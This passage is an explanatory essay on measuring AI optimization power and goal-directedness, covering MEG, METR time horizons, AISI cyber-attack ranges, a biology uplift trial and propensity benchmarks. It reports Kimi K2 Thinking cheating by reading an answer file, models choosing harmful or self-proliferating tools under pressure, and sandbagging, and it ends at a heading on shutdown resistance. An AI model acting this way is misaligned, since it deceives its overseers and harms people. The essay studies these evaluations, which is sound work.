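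Another repair, based on work by John Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities, so that each extra unit of utility doubles the probability assigned to an outcome. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to making outcomes as unsurprising as possible under those probabilities, and surprise can be measured in bits. But the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits. The post ends without settling on a repair.

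### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start from a question about prediction instead of achievement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict what it does. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) puts a number on how much it helps. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decision to explain and a utility function that might explain it. For the mouse, the decision is which way to go, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
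2. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These are the maximum entropy policies, and they describe mice that want the cheese with every level of competence, without assuming anything else about them.
3. Pick the maximum entropy policy that best predicts what the real mouse does, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices.
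4. Subtract the same average for a prediction that gives every option an equal chance.

As a formula, for a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

where m runs through the maximum entropy policies for U, m(d) is the probability that m gives to the decision d in the situation where the agent made it, and n is the number of options at that decision. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what π does.

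In a single decision, a maximum entropy policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy gets closer to optimal. For the 80% mouse, the best prediction has β = log 2 and an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A 50–50 prediction has an average log probability of log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

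MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties that a measure of this kind should have. One is that adding a constant to the utilities, or multiplying them by any number except zero, does not change the result. Of the repairs to Yudkowsky's measure, only the one that counts from the worst outcome gives the same result under both a new zero and a new unit, and an impossible trap can change its result. A new unit does not affect MEG because β adjusts. If the utilities double, the best-fitting β halves and the prediction stays the same. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese would seem more goal-directed after the doubling, because its average log probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018.

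MEG also has bounds. A policy that acts at random scores 0. The maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal policy. One choice between two options therefore adds at most 0.69 nats, and three such choices add at most 2.08. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task provides more chances to collect evidence. Third, a system's MEG is zero for anything it can't affect.

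Multiplying the utilities by −1 also leaves MEG unchanged, so it doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs to it, so both score 0.69. The paper defends this by arguing that neither pattern is likely to be an accident. It also offers a simple fix, which is to negate the score of any policy that does worse than random.

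In a Markov decision process, the setting of the power-seeking theorem, the best-fitting β is the one at which the model agent gets the same expected utility as the real agent. It follows from the formula that MEG for a known utility function depends on a policy only through its expected utility. A mouse that always succeeds when the cheese is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right, also scores 0.19. So when the goal is known, MEG measures task performance on a scale where random performance scores 0 and both better and worse performance score higher.

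When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. Their example is a recommendation system that someone suspects of influencing users' preferences, without knowing in which way. The mouse example is easier because the utility functions differ only in whether the mouse likes the cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care.

They also prove that if a system can influence some later variable only through an earlier one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variable as towards the later one. For example, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must be goal-directed about tomorrow. This means that testers don't need to watch a system for years. It also means that MEG can't always distinguish a goal that a system pursues for its own sake from a means to something else, and arguments about instrumental convergence depend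 on that distinction.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the goal in the top right without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

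In one experiment, they took an optimal policy and replaced a fraction of its moves with random ones. MEG for the true reward was 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.50 with 40% and practically zero from 70% on. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. MEG measured this way was higher throughout but fell similarly, from 26.1 to about 0.1, because no goal predicts highly random behaviour well.

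The other experiment kept the policies optimal but made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to as many as four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The general decline makes sense because when many policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

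When the network could choose the utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. But for the one-square goal, the search found a score of only 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck and gives only a lower bound.

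These results confirm that MEG behaves as intended in a world with forty squares. They also show that MEG can give very different scores to two policies that most people would probably call strongly goal-directed. An optimal policy scored 37.8 with one goal square, and a policy with one random move in ten scored 2.4.

### Which variables, and compared with what?

The choice of variables can determine a system's MEG. Every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. This is the same problem as with the 30 coin flips, and it is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in calculating a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes. They avoid the problem by measuring MEG with respect to the effects of the actions instead. They also mention the alternative of penalising complicated utility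 functions, which is closer to Yudkowsky's approach.

The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that the system is optimizing. If the mouse is after the warm spot behind the cheese, a tester who records only the cheese may get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high MEG as evidence of goal-directedness, but don't treat a low one as evidence that it is absent.

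MEG also reflects behaviour only in the situations tested. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get completely different scores, because that move takes them to different parts of the world. A system may also appear to pursue one goal when it is pursuing another that correlated with it during the test. Measuring MEG while changing the environment might separate the two, but the paper leaves this to future work.

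Evaluators also cannot calculate MEG from a log of past behaviour alone, because they need to run other policies in the same environment to find out what they would have achieved. This is easy in a grid world but very hard in a company's computer network or a stock exchange. Even with access, the calculation may take too much computing power in large environments.

Another weakness is that MEG compares the goal hypothesis only with chance. If a thermostat turns the heating on whenever it is cold and off whenever it is warm, the hypothesis that its goal is a comfortable room predicts its behavior perfectly. Its MEG for that one decision is therefore 0.69 nats, the same as the best mouse's. But the rule "it turns on below 18 degrees" predicts the behavior just as well without any goal. Yudkowsky's condition that there be no better description without optimization would exclude the thermostat,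 but MEG has no such condition. A high MEG on a simple task is thus not evidence of agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a definition that they expect to be easier to compute. It compares two ways of producing a policy, which are to pick one at random, or to pick a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way. If both ways are used equally often, a classifier can estimate this ratio without anyone specifying the policy's goal. For example, if the classifier assigns an 80% probability that a policy came from a reward function, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

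Xu and Rivera trained such classifiers on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in place. Policies with high scores stayed in place less often and tended to move to states with more options, which fits the power-seeking theorem. They then tried an analogous method on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of mathematics problems, and others on only one random token per problem, to imitate rare rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activations could distinguish the two groups, even on a different set of problems.

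This shows that the classifier can recognise how a model was trained. It is much less clear that training on fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that a ground truth for their tests is hard to establish.

### Goal-directedness relative to capability

An 80% mouse might have poor eyesight and be doing its best. It might also have perfect eyesight and not be very hungry. Its MEG is 0.19 either way. Everitt and colleagues criticise MEG and Xu and Rivera's definition for this reason: they don't separate how much a system wants to do something from how well it can. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

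GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return at that capability − random return)

Return is the total reward an agent collects, and all three terms are averages. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated the agent's abilities.

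Suppose the return is 1 if a mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise, and a mouse acting at random averages 0.5. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1 if that is the best it can do, but (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 if it could always succeed.

To use the formula, testers need to know the best return, which nobody can observe directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing a model on the separate parts of a task, then calculating how well it would do if it used the same abilities on the whole task. Most of the language models they tested scored below 1. The estimate assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together, and that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. A mouse that is equally lazy in the eyesight test and in the grid would violate the second assumption and score 1 despite its laziness.

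The formula also becomes unstable when ability is close to chance. Suppose a nearly blind mouse could succeed at most 51% of the time, so the denominator is 0.01. After 100 trials, the standard error of the mouse's success rate is about 5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.01 turns this into a standard error of about 5 in the score, whose maximum is supposed to be 1.

Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. A model may have other goals from its training, such as finishing quickly or keeping its answers short. A low score may mean that the model is pursuing one of those instead, so it isn't evidence that the model lacks goals.

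### How the measures rank the same mice

MacDermott and colleagues calculate the MEG of the mice that go to the cheese 80% and 100% of the time. The other figures in the table come from applying the definitions.

| Mouse | Expected bits | MEG (nats) | Capability-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time, and can't do better | 0.8 | 0.19 | 1 |
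| Goes to it 80% of the time, but could always succeed | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Goes either way at random, but could always succeed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese, but could always succeed | 0 | 0.69 | −1 |

All three measures are highest for the first mouse, but they differ on the others. Yudkowsky's bits measure only competence at achieving the goal, so they fall steadily from the mouse that always succeeds to the one that always fails. MEG for a known goal measures competence at either achieving the goal or avoiding it. The capability-conditioned score measures how much of its ability an agent uses, and whether it uses that ability for or against the goal.

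Ranking two systems by competence can give the opposite order from ranking them by effort. Suppose the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time can't do better, while a sharper mouse could always get it but does so 90% of the time. The sharper mouse has more bits (0.9 against 0.8) and a higher MEG (0.37 against 0.19), but a lower conditioned score (0.8 against 1). Likewise, a powerful AI system that makes a half-hearted attempt could achieve far more than a weak one that does everything it can. Someone assessing what a system could do to the world should worry more about the powerful one, but the conditioned score alone would rank the weak one higher.

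The measures also differ in how they respond to the size of the stakes, so neither measure of goal-directedness can substitute for a measure of optimization power. A person who deliberately presses the button for the best possible world chooses once between two options, so their MEG can't exceed 0.69 nats, however good that world is. Their conditioned score is 1, the same as for a person who carefully chooses the better of two sandwiches. Their optimization power can reach 30 bits, but only if the default covers all possible worlds.

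Each number in the table also depends on the assumption that the goal is cheese. If the last mouse hates cheese, reversing the ordering gives it 1 bit of optimization power and a conditioned score of 1. If a system reliably brought about the opposite of its assigned goal, a tester who knew only that goal would credit it with no optimization power. A MEG of 0.69 or a conditioned score of −1 would show that the system's failures weren't random.

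## Does a capability evaluation measure optimization power?

Yudkowsky's definition of optimization power requires a preference ordering and a default distribution. Testers always supply the preference ordering in a capability evaluation by deciding what counts as success, but they seldom work out how likely that success would have been without the model, so the evaluation rarely has a default distribution. How much the missing distribution matters depends on how they build the test.

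### From a threat model to a threshold

A dangerous-capability test starts from a threat model, which is an account of how an AI model could contribute to serious harm. For example, someone with no laboratory training might make a dangerous virus by following a chatbot's advice. Testers can't let anyone try this, so they choose a safer task that needs similar skills, such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Next, in a step called elicitation, they pick a version of the model, decide whether to switch off its safety filters, and give it tools and a token budget. They turn the results into a score, such as the share of attempts that succeed, and the developer compares the score with a threshold it should have chosen beforehand.

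Any of these steps can make the score a poor measure of the original risk. The threat model may overlook the route a real criminal would take, or the safer task may be much easier than the dangerous one. Carro and colleagues include the settings, tools and token budget in their description of what is being tested, so a score applies only to the model in that setup.

Developers want a warning before a model reaches a dangerous threshold, so some test for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear earlier. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that nobody can guarantee this order. A better elicitation method could reveal the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time.

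### METR's time horizon

METR scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon for each model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted this curve:

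p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the typical time taken by the people who succeeded, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 1/2. If h is one hour and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, the model has about an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task. This slope is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025).

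A model with a one-hour time horizon can reliably complete some one-hour tasks and reliably fails others, rather than having an even chance on every one. Task length alone therefore doesn't show which of these tasks the model can do. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data, which by then covered 228 tasks, and compared repeated runs of the same AI on the same task. They found that 83% of these sets of runs contained only successes or only failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if task length were all that mattered.

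Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measure also depends on who is timed. On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

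Estimates of individual models' horizons are rough. METR (2026) put the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for newer models, which succeed at most of the available tasks. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%. The horizon may also partly measure persistence. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model, and judged that the model gave up too early in 16 of them.

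One of METR's shortest tasks lists four file names and asks which one is a shell script. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a right answer counts as 2 bits of optimization power, the maximum for this task. Answering a hundred independent four-option questions correctly would count as 200 bits, because random guessing would manage that only once in 4¹⁰⁰ tries. That is an enormous amount of optimization power over an answer sheet, but it needn't give the model any power over anything else.

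The longer tasks have no such obvious default, since random typing would practically never produce a working program. We could instead use a skilled person as the default. METR has some of the data for this, since professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at its longer tasks. If we pool those attempts, a success represents about 1 bit of optimization compared with one attempt by a professional. But METR calculates a task's length only from the successful attempts, so the horizon doesn't take into account the failure rate that this default would need.

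The horizon also doesn't depend on how completing a task would affect the world. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies is an eight-hour task in METR's collection, and an eight-hour break-in at a bank would count the same.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds tests whose goals are closer to real harm. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to attack. In the range called The Last Ones, a model has to steal sensitive data from a company's protected database. This takes 32 steps, including scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones,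 and the agent has standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance. The newer version also solved the other range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because the April version had never solved it.

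AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. There were no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given network access.

To express a completion in bits, we would need to know how often it would happen by default, and random behaviour doesn't give us a usable estimate. If a program made a billion attempts at the range using random commands and never finished, we could say with 95% confidence that a completion is worth at least about 28 bits, but it might be worth 30 or 3,000. If we instead assumed a number of actions available at each step, with only one of them right, the result would depend entirely on the number we chose.

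| Default | Chance of finishing the range | Bits for a completion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 0 | Infinite |
| A random choice among 1,000 actions at each step | 1 in 10⁹⁶ | 319 |
| A random choice among 100 actions at each step | 1 in 10⁶⁴ | 213 |
| Someone attacks with GPT-5.5 | 3 in 10 | 1.7 |

The number of bits for finishing the range is therefore undefined until someone chooses a default, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. If criminals can already use GPT-5.5, the last row is the most relevant for deciding whether to release another model. With that default, the newer Mythos Preview averages 1.0 bits and GPT-5.5 averages 0.5, so the new model adds only about half a bit. If criminals have no other way of attacking, it adds far more.

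### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling loops of DNA, and producing a virus that carries a harmless fluorescent protein.

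Four people with the models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. If the internet group is the default, completing the core tasks is worth 3.9 bits. The group with the models averaged 0.20 bits and the internet group 0.26, so the models added no measurable optimization power. The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, an average of 0.59 bits compared with 0.47.

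The result also depends on how outcomes are ordered. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the group with the models than in the group without. Someone who ranks outcomes by how far people got would say that the models probably helped a little, even though someone who cares only about finished viruses would say that they made no difference.

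This trial comes closer to measuring optimization power than METR's horizon or AISI's range does, because it shows what people achieved without the model. Carro and colleagues exclude such studies from their definition of capability evaluations because the studies measure the effect of giving people a model, but arguments about misuse depend on that effect. The effect is less relevant to loss of control, where a novice's clumsy questions wouldn't limit what the model could do.

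The trial was too small to settle the question even for misuse. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that a doubling of the odds would probably have gone unnoticed. The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image to them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Later models or more practiced users might do much better.

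### One scale or a profile of abilities?

All three tests cover particular tasks, but people arguing about catastrophe often treat a system's power as one quantity. The simplest way to get such a quantity is to assume that every model has a single level of ability and every task a single level of difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses statistical methods based on this assumption to combine many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index isn't tied to an outside scale such as human time. This lets it combine more benchmarks but makes its numbers harder to interpret.

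Some evidence supports a single scale. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the estimates almost matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability at its tasks than of time. But neither result shows that one number is enough, and Nguyen and Fithian assume that it is.

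The evidence against a single scale comes from tasks that are less alike. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models see poorly. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score means little unless the testers state their theory of capability. Averaging the answers assumes that every question is equally informative. Another theory lists separate skills and the questions that require each one. For example, "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction, although a model without one of those skills might still guess the answer.

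The choice of theory matters most when a task needs several skills at once. One model might succeed 90% of the time at writing attack code and 10% of the time at fooling employees, while another succeeds 50% of the time at each. Both average 50%. If a break-in needs both skills, and success at one is independent of success at the other, the first model succeeds 9% of the time and the second 25%.

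A profile can also show why a model failed, which a single score would hide. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish the industrial range, but it got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary office computers. AISI points out that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

So a single scale seems good enough for comparing generations of models, but not for judging whether a model could carry out a particular plan. Even the evidence for the trend across generations comes mostly from one source. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected 71 measurements that people use to forecast AI progress, and 52 of them came from METR's time-horizon work.

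### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Finishing the attack range shows that a model is able to do it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, may have had bad luck, the wrong tools, too few tokens or poor instructions, or may be sandbagging. A model with a success rate as high as 26% could still fail all ten of its attempts through bad luck, at 95% confidence.

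*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a 2024 example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software memory errors in the first tests. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

Testers sometimes deliberately restrict a model. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons for hacking, because recent models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI can conclude from the suite only that its horizon is long. Performance on the ranges rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used during the attempt, and AISI saw no plateau. A model would therefore probably score higher with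 a billion tokens than the best score recorded with 100 million.

But a score is a lower bound only on performance at the same kind of task, under conditions at least as favourable. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks can overstate what a model can do elsewhere. Developers can train models on very similar problems, and sometimes the test questions leak into the training data. Real tasks are also messier. For example, Mythos Preview's score in a cyber range without defenders is not a lower bound on how it would do against a bank's security team.

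Kapoor and colleagues tried to reduce both errors by having an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The task was real, and the experimenters could step in when an obstacle had nothing to do with the ability they were studying. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. However, a single success can't show how often the agent would succeed.

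### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything the model can do. But developers need something like an upper bound whenever they argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

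Hubinger's answer is to train the model on the task, which would make a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply examples, such as known security flaws, but object that nobody can supply examples of an attack no human has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart also concede that criminals can misuse only the abilities they manage to bring out of a model. If testers have better access, more skill and more time than a criminal, and still can't get the model to help with an attack, then the criminal probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this standard, particularly against a hostile government, and any advantage in access disappears if someone steals the model.

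The laboratory trial provides an example of an upper bound. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, and that the true figure is probably below 2.6. This is evidence against a large effect, but only for the novices, models and eight-week period in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this bound as a worst case.

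Much of the dispute therefore depends on who is assumed to be using the ability. Tests can support an upper bound on what a particular kind of person could do with the model on a particular budget, but not on what the model could do on its own, because it might find uses for its abilities that the testers never thought of, without being prompted.

### How good is the proxy?

Capability evaluations measure part of optimization power, namely how reliably a system reaches a given goal with given affordances. The tester has to supply the goal, because optimization power can't be measured without one. But a score on one goal doesn't show how well the model would do on another. The score also doesn't show how much difference the model made unless there is a default outcome to compare it with.

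A proxy should also rise and fall with the property it stands for, and capability evaluations can do this even when the default chance of success is unknown. Suppose a task is pass or fail and has a default success probability of q. A model that succeeds with probability p then averages p × log₂(1/q) bits. Since q is the same for every model, the model with the highest success rate also has the most bits. AISI can therefore rank models by their optimization power in its range without being able to calculate it for any of them.

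This breaks down when testers average over different tasks. If one model answers the shell-script question but fails the range, and another does the opposite, both pass half the tests. Yet the first has 2 bits of optimization power and the second has hundreds, using the random defaults in the table. The same happens when the default changes. Once every attacker has an equally good model, a new model adds nothing to what attackers can already do, but its test score stays the same.

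The link between capability scores and optimization power is weakest outside the test setting. Hong and colleagues note that leading models beat experts on written biology tests, yet models of the same generation gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory. AISI's cyber ranges leave out the people who would try to stop a real attack, but the loss-of-control argument requires a system to overcome such people.

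A capability evaluation is therefore a reasonable proxy for ranking models by how well they can pursue an assigned goal under test conditions, but a poor one for how much a model could change events in the world. To estimate the latter, testers would also need to measure what happens without the model, as Hong and colleagues did, and include opponents who fight back, as AISI plans to do in future ranges.

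## Does a propensity evaluation measure goal-directedness?

A capability evaluation gives the model a goal, so it can't show what the model would pursue if it weren't given one. Propensity evaluations leave the model more choice. A model may keep choosing something harmful because the harm serves a goal of its own, but it may also do so out of habit, because it is playing a part that the prompt suggests, or because it misread an instruction.

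### Asking a model about itself

The easiest propensity evaluation to run is a questionnaire. Testers ask a model what it would do in some situation, or whether a description fits it, and count the answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that these questions often don't put the model in a real situation, so its answers have no consequences.

A model's answers can also differ sharply from its behaviour. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models whether they were allowed to use certain harmful tools. On average, the models answered "no" in over 99% of cases. When given tasks with those tools available, the same models used them in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios.

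The question was about permission, so this gap doesn't show that the models lied. Similarly, asking drivers what the speed limit is tests their knowledge of the law and reveals little about how fast they drive.

Asking a model about its past actions also has problems. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a number-guessing game in which the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes cheated by reading the file that contained the answer. Kimi answered "yes" 80% of the time when asked in the same conversation whether this was legitimate, but never when it was given a record of the game and asked as an outsider. An evaluator with only one of these figures could draw the wrong conclusion about what the model "believed".

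### Tempting a model with a harmful tool

PropensityBench is an agentic benchmark, meaning that models work through tasks using software tools. Sehwag and colleagues simulate the tools to try to separate tendency from ability, since a model that couldn't make a chemical weapon can still choose a tool that supposedly makes one.

In each of the 979 scenarios, a safe tool and a harmful tool are both supposed to complete the task. The instructions name the harmful tool and warn the model about the consequences of using it. But every call to the safe tool returns an error, and the model is told that it isn't at fault. It then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders change from automated systems to executives and board members. Other versions use money, scarce resources,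 threats to the agent, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. Combining each scenario with each of the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests, which cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (for example, a model copying itself).

A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at least once. The table gives some of Sehwag and colleagues' results.

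| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The last column, which is the most informative, shows the results after the researchers renamed the harmful tools but kept their functions and warnings the same. For example, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". If a model avoided these tools because it was pursuing the goal of preventing harm, the new names shouldn't have mattered much, but they nearly quadrupled o4-mini's rate of harmful tool use. Some of the good behaviour therefore looks like a habit of avoiding alarming words.

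The effect of pressure is harder to interpret because the pressured tests also last longer. If a model had a 5% chance of using the harmful tool at each stage, whatever the messages contained, it would have a 49% chance of using it at least once in thirteen stages. Sehwag and colleagues found that some models made over 90% of their harmful calls immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered. But one of those models was GPT-4o, which often gave up on a stage and triggered the next message, so many of its actions would have followed a message anyway. Sending other models neutral reminders instead of pressure messages would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of extra chances.

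The models' most common justification for using a harmful tool was that the task required it. This is consistent with pursuing a goal, but the testers had supplied the goal. Sehwag and colleagues also assume that the agent is competent and goal-directed, so their benchmark can't independently test whether it is.

### Too little and too much

A lower rate of harmful behaviour counts as better, but in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' two-curve formula, a model does best when its tendency falls within an ideal band, neither too weak nor too strong. The width of the band depends on the task. Suppose a model slightly prefers red things and has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $200, it will probably still choose blue. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red could make it fail. The band is narrower for the second choice, but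 an unbiased model should get both right.

The rescaling in the formula stops a narrower band from having a lower peak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also replace the slope a with

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

where r is half the band's width. This makes the curves steeper when the band is narrow and keeps the chance of success at the edges close to a half. For example, take a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion, with a = 1. A model at −1 is certain to succeed, a model at either edge has a 54% chance, and a model at 3 has a 4% chance.

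The researchers tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). Each had about 250 multiple-choice questions. They used system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation, to push twelve models towards one side or the other at seven strengths from −3 to +3, and estimated each model's position from its answers. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed strength and the estimate was at least 0.9. One exception was GPT-4o on introversion, at 0.60.

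This is good evidence that the method detects a tendency when one is present. It also shows that a few sentences of instructions can change a model's scores on most of these scales without any change to the model. A score therefore describes a model together with its instructions. A model that acts recklessly because it was prompted to may simply be playing the part well.

Adding propensities to capabilities improves predictions of success only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge) to 18 abilities raised the average score by just under 0.02. They also tried six existing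 benchmarks not designed around a propensity. The gain was 0.019 when the classifier had never seen the benchmark, and 0.0015 when it had trained on other questions from the same benchmark. They expect propensities to matter more in long tasks that models carry out as agents.

### Did the models resist shutdown in order to survive?

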